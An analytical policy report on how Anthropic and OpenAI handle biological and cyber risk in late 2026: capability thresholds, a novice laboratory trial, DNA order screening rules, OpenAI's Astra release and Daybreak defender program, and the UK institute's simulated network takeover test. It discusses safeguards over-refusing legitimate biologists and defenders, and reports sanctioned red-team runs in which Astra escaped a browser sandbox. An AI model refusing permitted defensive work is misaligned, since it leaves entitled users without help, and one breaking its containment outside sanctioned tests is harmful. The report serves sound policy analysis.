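The objection is about the total risk and the reply is about a single firm's choice, so both can be right. A company may be justified in refusing to stop alone, but ten companies that reason this way still end up at 5%, and the reply doesn't show that this is acceptable. A company that relies on marginal risk should therefore also want a limit that binds everyone, which is why Anthropic's duty to report on its advocacy matters.

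### Whether the clauses have come into use

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others continued without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". Its November announcement that it had met the automated-research threshold probably makes the two delay commitments relevant, because they apply to models that cross it, but neither is necessarily in force. By Amodei's account, Anthropic probably gave up much of its lead when it held back Mythos, so it would be hard to show that no competitor is close, and at least as hard to show that every close competitor has contained the risk. The 14-day wait and the postponed training run don't depend on either finding, because Anthropic is free to be more cautious than its rules require.

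OpenAI's best-known decisions of the autumn went in the opposite direction from section 4.3. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said had hurt it competitively. In November it said it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not yet meet the company's standards. In both cases it accepted a delay without knowing whether its rivals would do the same.

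If OpenAI formally uses its rule, that should be easy to recognize because the company has to announce it. Anthropic's reliance on marginal risk could take longer to become public. The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the next one after August 2026 is due by February 2027. It must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than those it has already analyzed publicly.

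## Biological weapons: safeguards in the model and controls outside it

Someone who gets dangerous advice from a careless company's model still has to obtain materials and make them work in a laboratory, so there is a chance to stop a biological attack whichever model the attacker used. AI companies guard their own models against this misuse, but their leaders have also asked Congress to regulate the firms that make DNA to order.

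### The thresholds compared

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns known weapons and people with little training. The upper one mainly concerns new weapons.

| | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, known weapons | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic, new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with basic relevant training | Individuals or groups with basic technical training | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | A well-funded team that lacks a rare specialist |
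| Help with what | Creating a known threat | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploying it | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated or new one automatically | Designing and deploying a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | No date given | No date given | The best AI models of 2023 |

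The lower thresholds differ slightly. Anthropic's covers deploying a weapon as well as producing one, so a model that helped a novice only with production would reach OpenAI's threshold but might not reach Anthropic's.

The upper thresholds differ more. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can operate laboratory equipment through the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement, even if governments already regulate the resulting agent. Anthropic would probably place the same model at its lower threshold, because the weapon is not new. OpenAI compares new agents with Class A agents, which US health authorities consider the most dangerous and which include smallpox and anthrax. It warns that a new agent of that severity could kill millions of people, "with few available societal safeguards".

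Neither company specifies how much help a model must give to cross its threshold. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold could mean enabling one in 10,000 novices or all of them. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is no more exact, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

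Both companies first applied the lower threshold as a precaution. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which could operate a computer for its user, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies have since made the matching protections a standard part of releasing their leading models.

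The upper thresholds have had less effect so far. Neither company appears to have placed a model over its upper biological threshold by the summer of 2026. OpenAI declared its first Critical model, Astra, in September 2026 because of its cybersecurity capabilities, which implies that no earlier model had been Critical in biology.

### Evidence from the laboratory

By June 2026, AI models were outperforming virologists with doctorates on written questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But written tests don't measure whether a beginner would ask a model the right questions, recognize a bad answer or have the manual skill to follow a good one.

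*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a test of this with 153 novices in a real laboratory, the largest public randomized trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone, on harmless tasks that stand in for the skills of concern. Independent judges assessed the results, and the team registered its statistical plan before learning who was in which group.

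In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (four of about 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five of about 76) of those who had only the internet. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped novices complete the sequence.

The trial would probably also have missed a moderate benefit. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed roughly thirteen, more than two and a half times the success rate, for an ordinary significance test to detect a difference. A smaller improvement could still matter to a government worried about terrorism.

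The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. Pooling these results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have made success about a quarter less likely or more than doubled it, though a modest benefit fits the data best. Small benefits can also compound, so if AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The completion rates showed no such effect, but nine successes in total are too few to rule it out.

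A common explanation for why the models didn't help more is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND reviewed participants' conversations with the models from what appears to be the same trial. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. This makes the result less reassuring, because a better model can give correct advice even though it won't give a novice hands-on skill.

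The trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. It shouldn't be cited as evidence that they are safe, and it is only weak evidence that they are dangerous. Because this is the best public experiment, the lower threshold remains in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity".

A trial of novices provides even less evidence about the upper thresholds, which concern experts, well-funded teams and automated laboratories. The evidence there comes from legitimate research, and Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes two recent examples. In August 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria and might help doctors develop treatments. Earlier in the year, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated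 laboratory. The combined system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of producing a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram.

Neither result meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. The viruses were no threat to people, and the automated laboratory still needed staff to keep it running. But both results show early versions of the two abilities in that definition, designing something new and doing laboratory work without human help. The first result also came from research institutions, which the frontier developers' safety frameworks don't bind.

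### Protections and exemptions for biologists

For biology, the companies rely on much the same safeguards as for other severe misuse: refusals, classifiers, monitoring and protection of the weights. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's procedures, describes how the company uses classifiers and monitoring. When employees use a new model for everyday work, OpenAI applies the same classifiers against help with biological weapons as it does for the public. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for customers who may be misusing a model for biology. They can compare several accounts, which a classifier that checks one conversation at a time can't do.

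*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that such monitoring makes this kind of misuse relatively low-stakes. Small incidents would probably come before large ones, and a company that runs the model on its own servers could withdraw it after noticing the misuse. This is plausible for fraud and many cyberattacks, but less reassuring for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful attack could be the large one.

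Safeguards that block dangerous biology will also block some useful biology, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask about the same pathogen. Both companies therefore make exceptions. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its classifiers. OpenAI offers a separate life-science model, GPT-6 Rosalind, only to customers it has vetted, at three times the price of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI counts this program among its defenses because it can keep the most capable biological tools from the public while still letting vetted customers use them.

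Vetting is a sensible compromise, but it depends on the assumption that qualified people with a legitimate employer are safe. One counterexample is the 2001 anthrax letters, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, who would presumably have passed any vetting by an AI company. Such a person also needs less help than a novice, so giving him a model may add little danger at the lower threshold. It could add much more if the model can replace a rare specialist.

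It is harder to tell how much the safeguards obstruct legitimate research. Anthropic's lighter classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but that is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. If, hypothetically, biology made up 2% of requests and all the extra refusals fell on it, the classifiers would be turning away 19% of biological questions. A low overall rate therefore doesn't show that virologists are rarely refused. A useful figure would cover working biologists, separate those with exemptions from those without, and include the time they spent getting approved.

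The safeguards also burden some researchers more than others. A university department or a drug company can document its work and pay for special access. A small laboratory, or a researcher in a country where the program doesn't operate, may have to use the public version or turn to an open-weight model with fewer restrictions. If they choose the open-weight model, the safeguard has inconvenienced a legitimate scientist without keeping anything from an attacker, who can download the same model.

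### What the companies hand to governments

Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development when a model becomes Critical in biology, and should also "contribute towards improved public policy and pandemic preparedness". Anthropic's planned recommendations to policymakers on new weapons serve a similar purpose. Amodei has since taken a proposal on biological weapons to the United Nations.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, wants more spending on vaccine research, hospital readiness and other pandemic preparations. It is reasonable to ask society for these, because an AI company can refuse to explain how to make a pathogen but can't stockpile vaccines or run a hospital. The preparations would be useful whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate, and whether or not AI was involved.

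In its framework, however, OpenAI promises to contribute to better defenses as soon as a model reaches High in cybersecurity, but in biology only at Critical, when a model may already be able to help create an agent that could kill millions. The reverse order would make more sense, because governments need years to build up vaccine production and disease surveillance and can't do much of that between a test result and a product launch. OpenAI may well do more than its framework requires.

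Both promises are also easy to keep because neither company commits to a date, a budget or a particular policy. A short paper for officials could count as fulfilling them. Outsiders can judge the companies better by their support for specific measures, and the clearest example is the screening of DNA orders.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA much as they order other laboratory supplies. They send a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier makes it. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can reconstruct viruses from synthetic DNA, so a supplier can sometimes stop an attack by refusing an order.

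In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers screen orders. The supplier compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Many firms follow a protocol that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, based on US government guidance.

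Screening by DNA suppliers can work even when every safeguard on AI models has failed. In the earlier calculation, about 53% of attackers got help once half of them could find an unguarded model. If DNA suppliers turned away 70% of those attackers, only 16% of all attackers would have both the advice and the material. Without screening, strengthening the company's own safeguards only reduced the 53% to about 51%. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a company might reasonably put effort into controls in another industry.

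Screening has a weakest-link problem, because an attacker whom one supplier refuses can try another. Gammack writes that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. Screening also costs money and delays some orders, and a careful firm occasionally has to turn away business that a careless one will accept. This situation closely resembles the one Anthropic describes among AI developers. Like Anthropic, responsible suppliers want the government to impose binding rules on their competitors.

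AI may also make the screening less reliable. A database of known threats works best when an order resembles something already in it. In October 2025, *Science* published a study in which some protein sequences that AI had redesigned got past the screening software in computer tests. The study didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the software companies had shipped fixes before it was published. Hindustan Times sensibly concludes that screening tools need continual upkeep, which someone has to fund.

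Better software won't remove some of screening's limits. Gronvall points out that researchers can modify DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. Screening also doesn't address most chemical weapons, which the AI companies group with biological weapons in their thresholds. For chemical weapons, the model's safeguards have to work alongside other controls, such as controls on materials.

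### The law in late 2026

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and prominent scientists signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening of DNA orders mandatory. The Decoder reports that they wanted Congress to act in its current session and to set uniform rules for all manufacturers, with records that would let investigators trace an order. The signatories called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive measures. DNA suppliers also support a law, which makes it hard to dismiss the letter as self-interest, although the proposal is convenient for AI companies because the cost would fall mainly on the suppliers and their customers.

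The White House acted first, issuing a national policy known as NSTM-6 on 5 November, fifteen months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The government is phasing in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

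To be certified, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- check who its customers are;
- report suspicious orders;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and run its own attacks on the screening tools and suppliers. Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

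The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run a job unless a verified screening tool has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to 王, Gronvall worries about the many machines already in laboratories, which the rule doesn't cover. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but doesn't require it.

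Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified compliance real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed it, but thinks some key terms remain vague and the minimum length leaves a gap. He expects a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions, which is another burden on legitimate science. Endy doubts NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

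The policy's largest gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from any supplier. A firm that sells to both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires this, and a firm that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker would presumably choose that kind of firm. The policy therefore gives the AI executives the verification and record-keeping they asked for, but not the uniform coverage, which matters most in a weakest-link problem. A later administration could also revise the policy without a vote in Congress.

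Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close the gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the Senate bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers. It would also set up a place to test biosecurity tools at NIST and require a review of the government's existing powers. Both bills were still pending in mid-November. NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, so it evidently doesn't expect the executives' deadline to be met. California has considered a similar requirement in Assembly Bill 1864, but Gammack warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to run and easy to avoid.

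Even a complete American law would leave foreign suppliers free to serve foreign customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that American rules could spread without a treaty because suppliers abroad would have to screen in order to sell in the United States. This is a good reason to expect more large exporters to screen, but suppliers that don't need American customers would have no such incentive.

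## Cyberattack capability: restricted release and the part played by governments

A cyberattack has no step like ordering DNA, where a supplier could stop the attacker. An attacker with a capable model, an ordinary computer and a target on the internet already has most of what they need, so the company that runs the model matters more here than in biology. The company also does more damage by refusing, because people who protect computers need the same help as people who break into them.

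### The cost of refusing everyone

Suppose a hospital engineer asks a model to check the program that stores patient records. The model finds a flaw where an overlong input overwrites other parts of the computer's memory, then writes a short program that uses the flaw to take over the server. Engineers need such a program, called a proof-of-concept exploit, to tell serious flaws from harmless ones and to confirm that a repair works, but a thief could use it to steal the records. The engineer's request and the thief's may look identical, and the only difference is whether the person has permission to test that server.

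Biological research can also help both sides, but defenders benefit more slowly. A virologist who learns how a pathogen spreads may need years to turn that knowledge into a vaccine, whereas a software maker can often fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of machines. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can remove some of the software flaws that attackers would later have found with it.

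OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the standard version of Astra with the version for approved defenders and shows how much defensive work the ordinary safeguards block.

| Request | Completed by standard Astra | Completed with approved defensive access |
|---|---|---|
| Write a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attack a system to test its defenses | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The standard version therefore refuses almost everyone who wants to confirm that a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards can also mistake work unrelated to security for an attack, especially when an agent runs for a long time. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but if a customer's own software calls the model, the task stops.

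### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI set its two cyber thresholds in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A "hardened" system is one with extra protection against intrusion.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
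| What OpenAI fears | Many more attacks of familiar kinds | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
| What OpenAI must do | Have safeguards ready before release, and protect against the model itself before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

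The boundary between High and Critical is less clear than it appears in the table. In December 2025, OpenAI described High as including models that could "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" (a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about). That description already covers much of the framework's definition of Critical. The two levels differ mostly in how many systems the model can break into, how serious the flaws are and how much help it needs.

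OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026, and a model reached Critical seven months later. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model just before Astra, was still at High. OpenAI found that Sol could discover flaws and build parts of an exploit but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

### Astra from the first warning to release

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical, after looking at the relevant test results for only a few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted model weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

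By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, but OpenAI reported that a "significant number" of workloads were still paused. The company moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. If a monitor detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were expected to pause the activity.

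OpenAI's experts gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system to attack. They supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. According to the system card, Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

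Tests by an outside company, Irregular, produced somewhat less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests may have used different definitions of "hardened." Together, they leave some doubt about whether Astra can break into "many" hardened systems, as the first version of the threshold requires. OpenAI was probably right to err on the side of caution, since more time or better tools might have produced more successes.

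OpenAI named Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September, describing it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The release was public, but at first only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber functions, with approved defenders to follow.

The threats OpenAI prepared for include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI calls the break-in a catastrophic-risk scenario, although the loss would fall well short of the hundreds of billions that the Preparedness Framework requires for severe harm. In practice, the company seems to guard against smaller cyberattacks than its formal definition covers.

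### Whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development until the safeguards were in place, as the framework required. But the framework called for a halt, and the partial pauses in August were consistent with only a slowdown.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI does not mention the instruction to halt. It says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and that these had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. It concludes that the safeguards meet the framework's general test for release, which applies to any dangerous model. It does not set out a separate Critical standard or say when it finished specifying one.

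OpenAI can argue that the duty to halt never took effect because it had already met the condition for continuing. It did not formally find Astra to be Critical until 1 September, and by then it had the new safeguards in place.

This defense fits the framework's wording better than its purpose. The framework requires protection during development because a Critical model could be dangerous before its release, whether or not the company has made a formal finding. A company could also avoid every halt by delaying its finding until the safeguards were ready. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and it disclosed its suspicion early. It also let work continue only under tighter controls, which may have achieved much of what a halt would have. Still, outsiders can't verify that the controls met a Critical standard if OpenAI hasn't published one.

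OpenAI has since built more products on Astra, including "dots," always-on agents that it had added to the system card by 29 September. In early November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. The company restricted that model to a few customers, but it moved from its first Critical model to a stronger one in nine weeks. The later pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra show that it was still willing to stop some work.

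### How Daybreak vets defenders

OpenAI's program for cyber defenders, Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes them as they stood in August:

- **Daybreak Blue** gives approved users the general models without the separate filters that block cyber requests. The model's own training still makes it refuse some of them. OpenAI recommends this level for most defenders, for tasks such as reviewing code, analyzing malicious software and responding to break-ins.
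- **Daybreak Red** gives access to models trained specially for security work, such as finding unknown flaws and combining several of them into one attack.

The access levels differ greatly on the most sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login check. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. Astra completes 3.5% with Blue access. A defender with Blue access can therefore find a flaw and prove it is real, but usually can't get help with a complete attack.

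To join, organizations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Users must attest that their work is legal and must stay within approved purposes, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since September it has required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that make it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password. It is also restricting access for organizations and countries it considers high-risk. The announcement includes no standard that applicants must meet, no rejection rate and no way to appeal.

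Vetting gets harder as a program grows. In September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. If each independently had a one in a thousand chance per year of letting an attacker into its account, the probability of at least one breach in a year would be about 86%. A stolen account might not lead to disaster, because OpenAI could notice the misuse and close the account. But the calculation shows why the company counts compromised trusted users as a threat, and why identity checks can't replace monitoring.

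OpenAI added further account checks for GPT-6 Cyber and had the model report to the company more often during high-risk work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarizes reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, says only a limited number of Red customers received the model at first. OpenAI also trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets, because it could attack the wrong system even when the customer is trustworthy.

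### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar choice five months earlier, in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer the model to the public. The company said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and feared that attackers would use the same ability.

Access went through a program called Project Glasswing, and Anthropic chose the partners itself. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The main criterion was therefore an organization's role in systems that many other people depend on.

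Anthropic's threshold table has no row for cyberattack, so no cyber threshold required the company to restrict the model. Anthropic said at the time that the decision was largely due to the model's cyber skills and did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can be more careful than its framework requires, as Anthropic was here, but outsiders had no published test for predicting the restriction or judging when it should end. According to Amodei, Anthropic held the model back from February to June.

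OpenAI's framework gives more warning of such a decision because it defines the level of ability that should prompt one. Yet OpenAI released its model with restrictions on some functions, while Anthropic, which has no cyber threshold, withheld its model from the public altogether. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presented OpenAI's program as a more open alternative to Anthropic's "tightly restricted" Mythos. This fits chief executive Sam Altman's broader defense of wide access. It also reflects OpenAI's reliance on safeguards to separate dangerous requests from the rest, whereas Anthropic relied first on limiting access to a short list of users.

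### What governments learned and tested

Governments took part in these releases as testers and customers. Anthropic said it had discussed Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model. When OpenAI first warned about Astra, it promised to work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organizations to test what the model could do. It did not name the agencies or offer them a veto, and OpenAI's leadership kept the final decision.

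Some agencies also use the models to defend their own countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen.

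A November report from ENISA and the EU's response team, CERT-EU, described a review that used several companies' models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws the models reported and confirmed 95% of them. This confirmation rate is good evidence that the models save defenders work, since earlier automated tools often produced long lists of false alarms. It doesn't show how many flaws the models missed, or what share of the reported flaws the maintainers had time to assess.

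An agency that depends on a company for access may be less willing to criticize it, which makes testing by a separate body such as the UK institute more valuable. A government can also contribute knowledge that no developer has about how hostile states attack. But a government test is advisory as long as the developer decides whether to act on the findings.

### The 32-step network attack

In the UK institute's best-known cyber test, a model has to take over a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model that is good at isolated puzzles can still fail, because it has to remember what it has learned, recover from mistakes and use stolen passwords to move from one machine to the next.

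| Model | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 |
| Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the increase from three successes to six reflects a doubling in skill. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The true success rate of a model with three successes in ten attempts could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

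A 30% success rate would be enough for many attackers, since three independent attempts would give them about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company, however, a failed attempt might alert the security staff and spoil the next one. The institute's network had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that these models can take over a small, weakly defended network when somebody directs them at it, but not that they could do the same to a well-defended bank.

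The GPT-5.5 result is the most relevant to restricted release, because the model matched the first version of Mythos Preview, yet OpenAI offered it for general use. The public version had safeguards, so an ordinary user might not have been able to repeat the attack. But Anthropic's restriction kept this level of ability scarce only until a competitor reached it, and after that the public also depended on OpenAI's filters.

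### How much time restriction can buy

Open-weight models place a firmer limit on restricted release, which keeps a level of cyber ability from attackers only until an open-weight model matches it. In July 2026, the UK institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If a matching model were released without safeguards, OpenAI could also invoke its marginal-risk clause.

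If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would reach its April level between August and November 2026. For Astra, released on 3 September, the range would be early January to early April 2027. These dates are rough, because a lag measured on one set of tasks may not hold for the next generation of models or for real attacks.

In that time, defenders must get access, find the flaws, report them, write and test repairs, and persuade everyone to install them. The last step is often the slowest, and publishing a repair can make the delay more dangerous, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Astra's perfect score on a benchmark that supplies both the flaw and its repair suggests how quickly a model might turn that information into an attack. An organization that updates its machines once a year could be at greater risk after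 a repair is published than before.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which the company aims to have used within six months, by early March 2027. That date is about two-thirds of the way through the period in which open-weight models might match Astra. OpenAI says the "defender's window" is narrowing. If open-weight models lag Astra by closer to four months than seven, attackers will have comparable models before the money is spent.

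Restriction may delay attackers for longer than this suggests. Developers of open-weight models can't easily copy a stronger model if they can't get its answers to train on. Defenders will also have newer models by the time attackers get one like Astra. A browser maker that checks every new version with the latest model might stay ahead of attackers indefinitely. A permanent lead of a few months helps the operator of an aging water plant much less, because its old equipment may be difficult to repair at all. Restriction postpones the danger to the plant but may not remove it.

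### Who gets protected first

When a company restricts a model, it also decides which defenders get help first. Critics object that a private business with customers and investors to please should not choose whether to protect a bank or a hospital first. The concern is reasonable. Amazon and Google, for example, were among the first partners for Mythos Preview and are also major investors in Anthropic. OpenAI is starting its billion-dollar program in the United States and says it intends to expand to partner countries afterward.

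There is still a good argument for giving a few very large companies access first. When Apple or Microsoft repairs its operating system, the repair reaches users who have never heard of Mythos. Repairing the software a small clinic already runs protects it better than giving it access to a model that nobody there has time to use. Anthropic's focus on critical software therefore benefited the public, whatever its commercial advantages.

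The argument fails for systems that only their owners can repair. A water utility may run a program written for it twenty years ago, or may have connected a modern program to the internet unsafely, and no large software company will fix either problem. OpenAI accepts much of this point, conceding that "No single company can secure the systems we all depend on." It now gives priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, and it has started a pilot program to train public-sector defenders.

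OpenAI also uses its models to repair shared software at its own expense. According to The Vanguard USA, GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and a search of Linux, the open-source operating system, covered 948 potential issues at a cost of $1.2 million. That is about $1,300 per issue, so a government or charity could afford similar work. Free repairs also make it matter less who has access to the models, because everyone who installs the repairs benefits.

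Some independent security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The figures partly support them, since Astra with Blue access still refuses nearly all of the most advanced requests. But the disadvantage is reduced while open-weight models remain several months behind, and Blue users can already find flaws and prove them. The disadvantage will grow as those models catch up, so limits that are sensible in September may be hard to justify by the following spring.

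Governments would not necessarily choose better. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret to exploit them, and a ministry might protect its own networks before anyone else's. But governments know which failures would harm the most people, and the public can hold them to account in ways it can't hold a company. The complaint is therefore strongest as a criticism of how the companies choose. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their criteria, report how many applicants they reject, and let an outside body hear appeals. They could do all of this without giving the models to more people or waiting for a competitor to do the same.

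## The case for wide access and the limits its advocates accept

OpenAI withholds Astra's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that powerful AI should be open to everyone. He can hold both positions because he thinks society should tolerate some harms, but not all, for the sake of AI's benefits. Deciding which harms to tolerate is difficult.

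### Altman's argument

In early October 2026, Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*). He would not give up those benefits in return for a guarantee of no hacks, scams or other misuse. His reason, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks*, is that he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI.

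Altman also wants people to have "agency", which means deciding for themselves how to use the technology. This supports wide access even when nobody can count the benefits in advance, because a company can't foresee every way that a patient, a teacher or a two-person business might use a general-purpose model. If it approved only the uses it had thought of, it would block many good ones.

He contrasted his view with that of people who think AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it" and distribute the benefits. He said he understood this position but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

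Altman makes an exception for "the really catastrophic risks", as quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. His example was a serious loss of control. It is less clear whether he would also make an exception for a very large cyberattack. He included "major hacks" among the harms he would not restrict AI to eliminate, yet OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of $1 billion in damage from a single incident. He may only have meant that preventing every major hack is the wrong goal, but his main rival, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, doesn't ask for that either. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei accepts that developers can never reduce the risks "to precisely zero".

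### What OpenAI has put in writing

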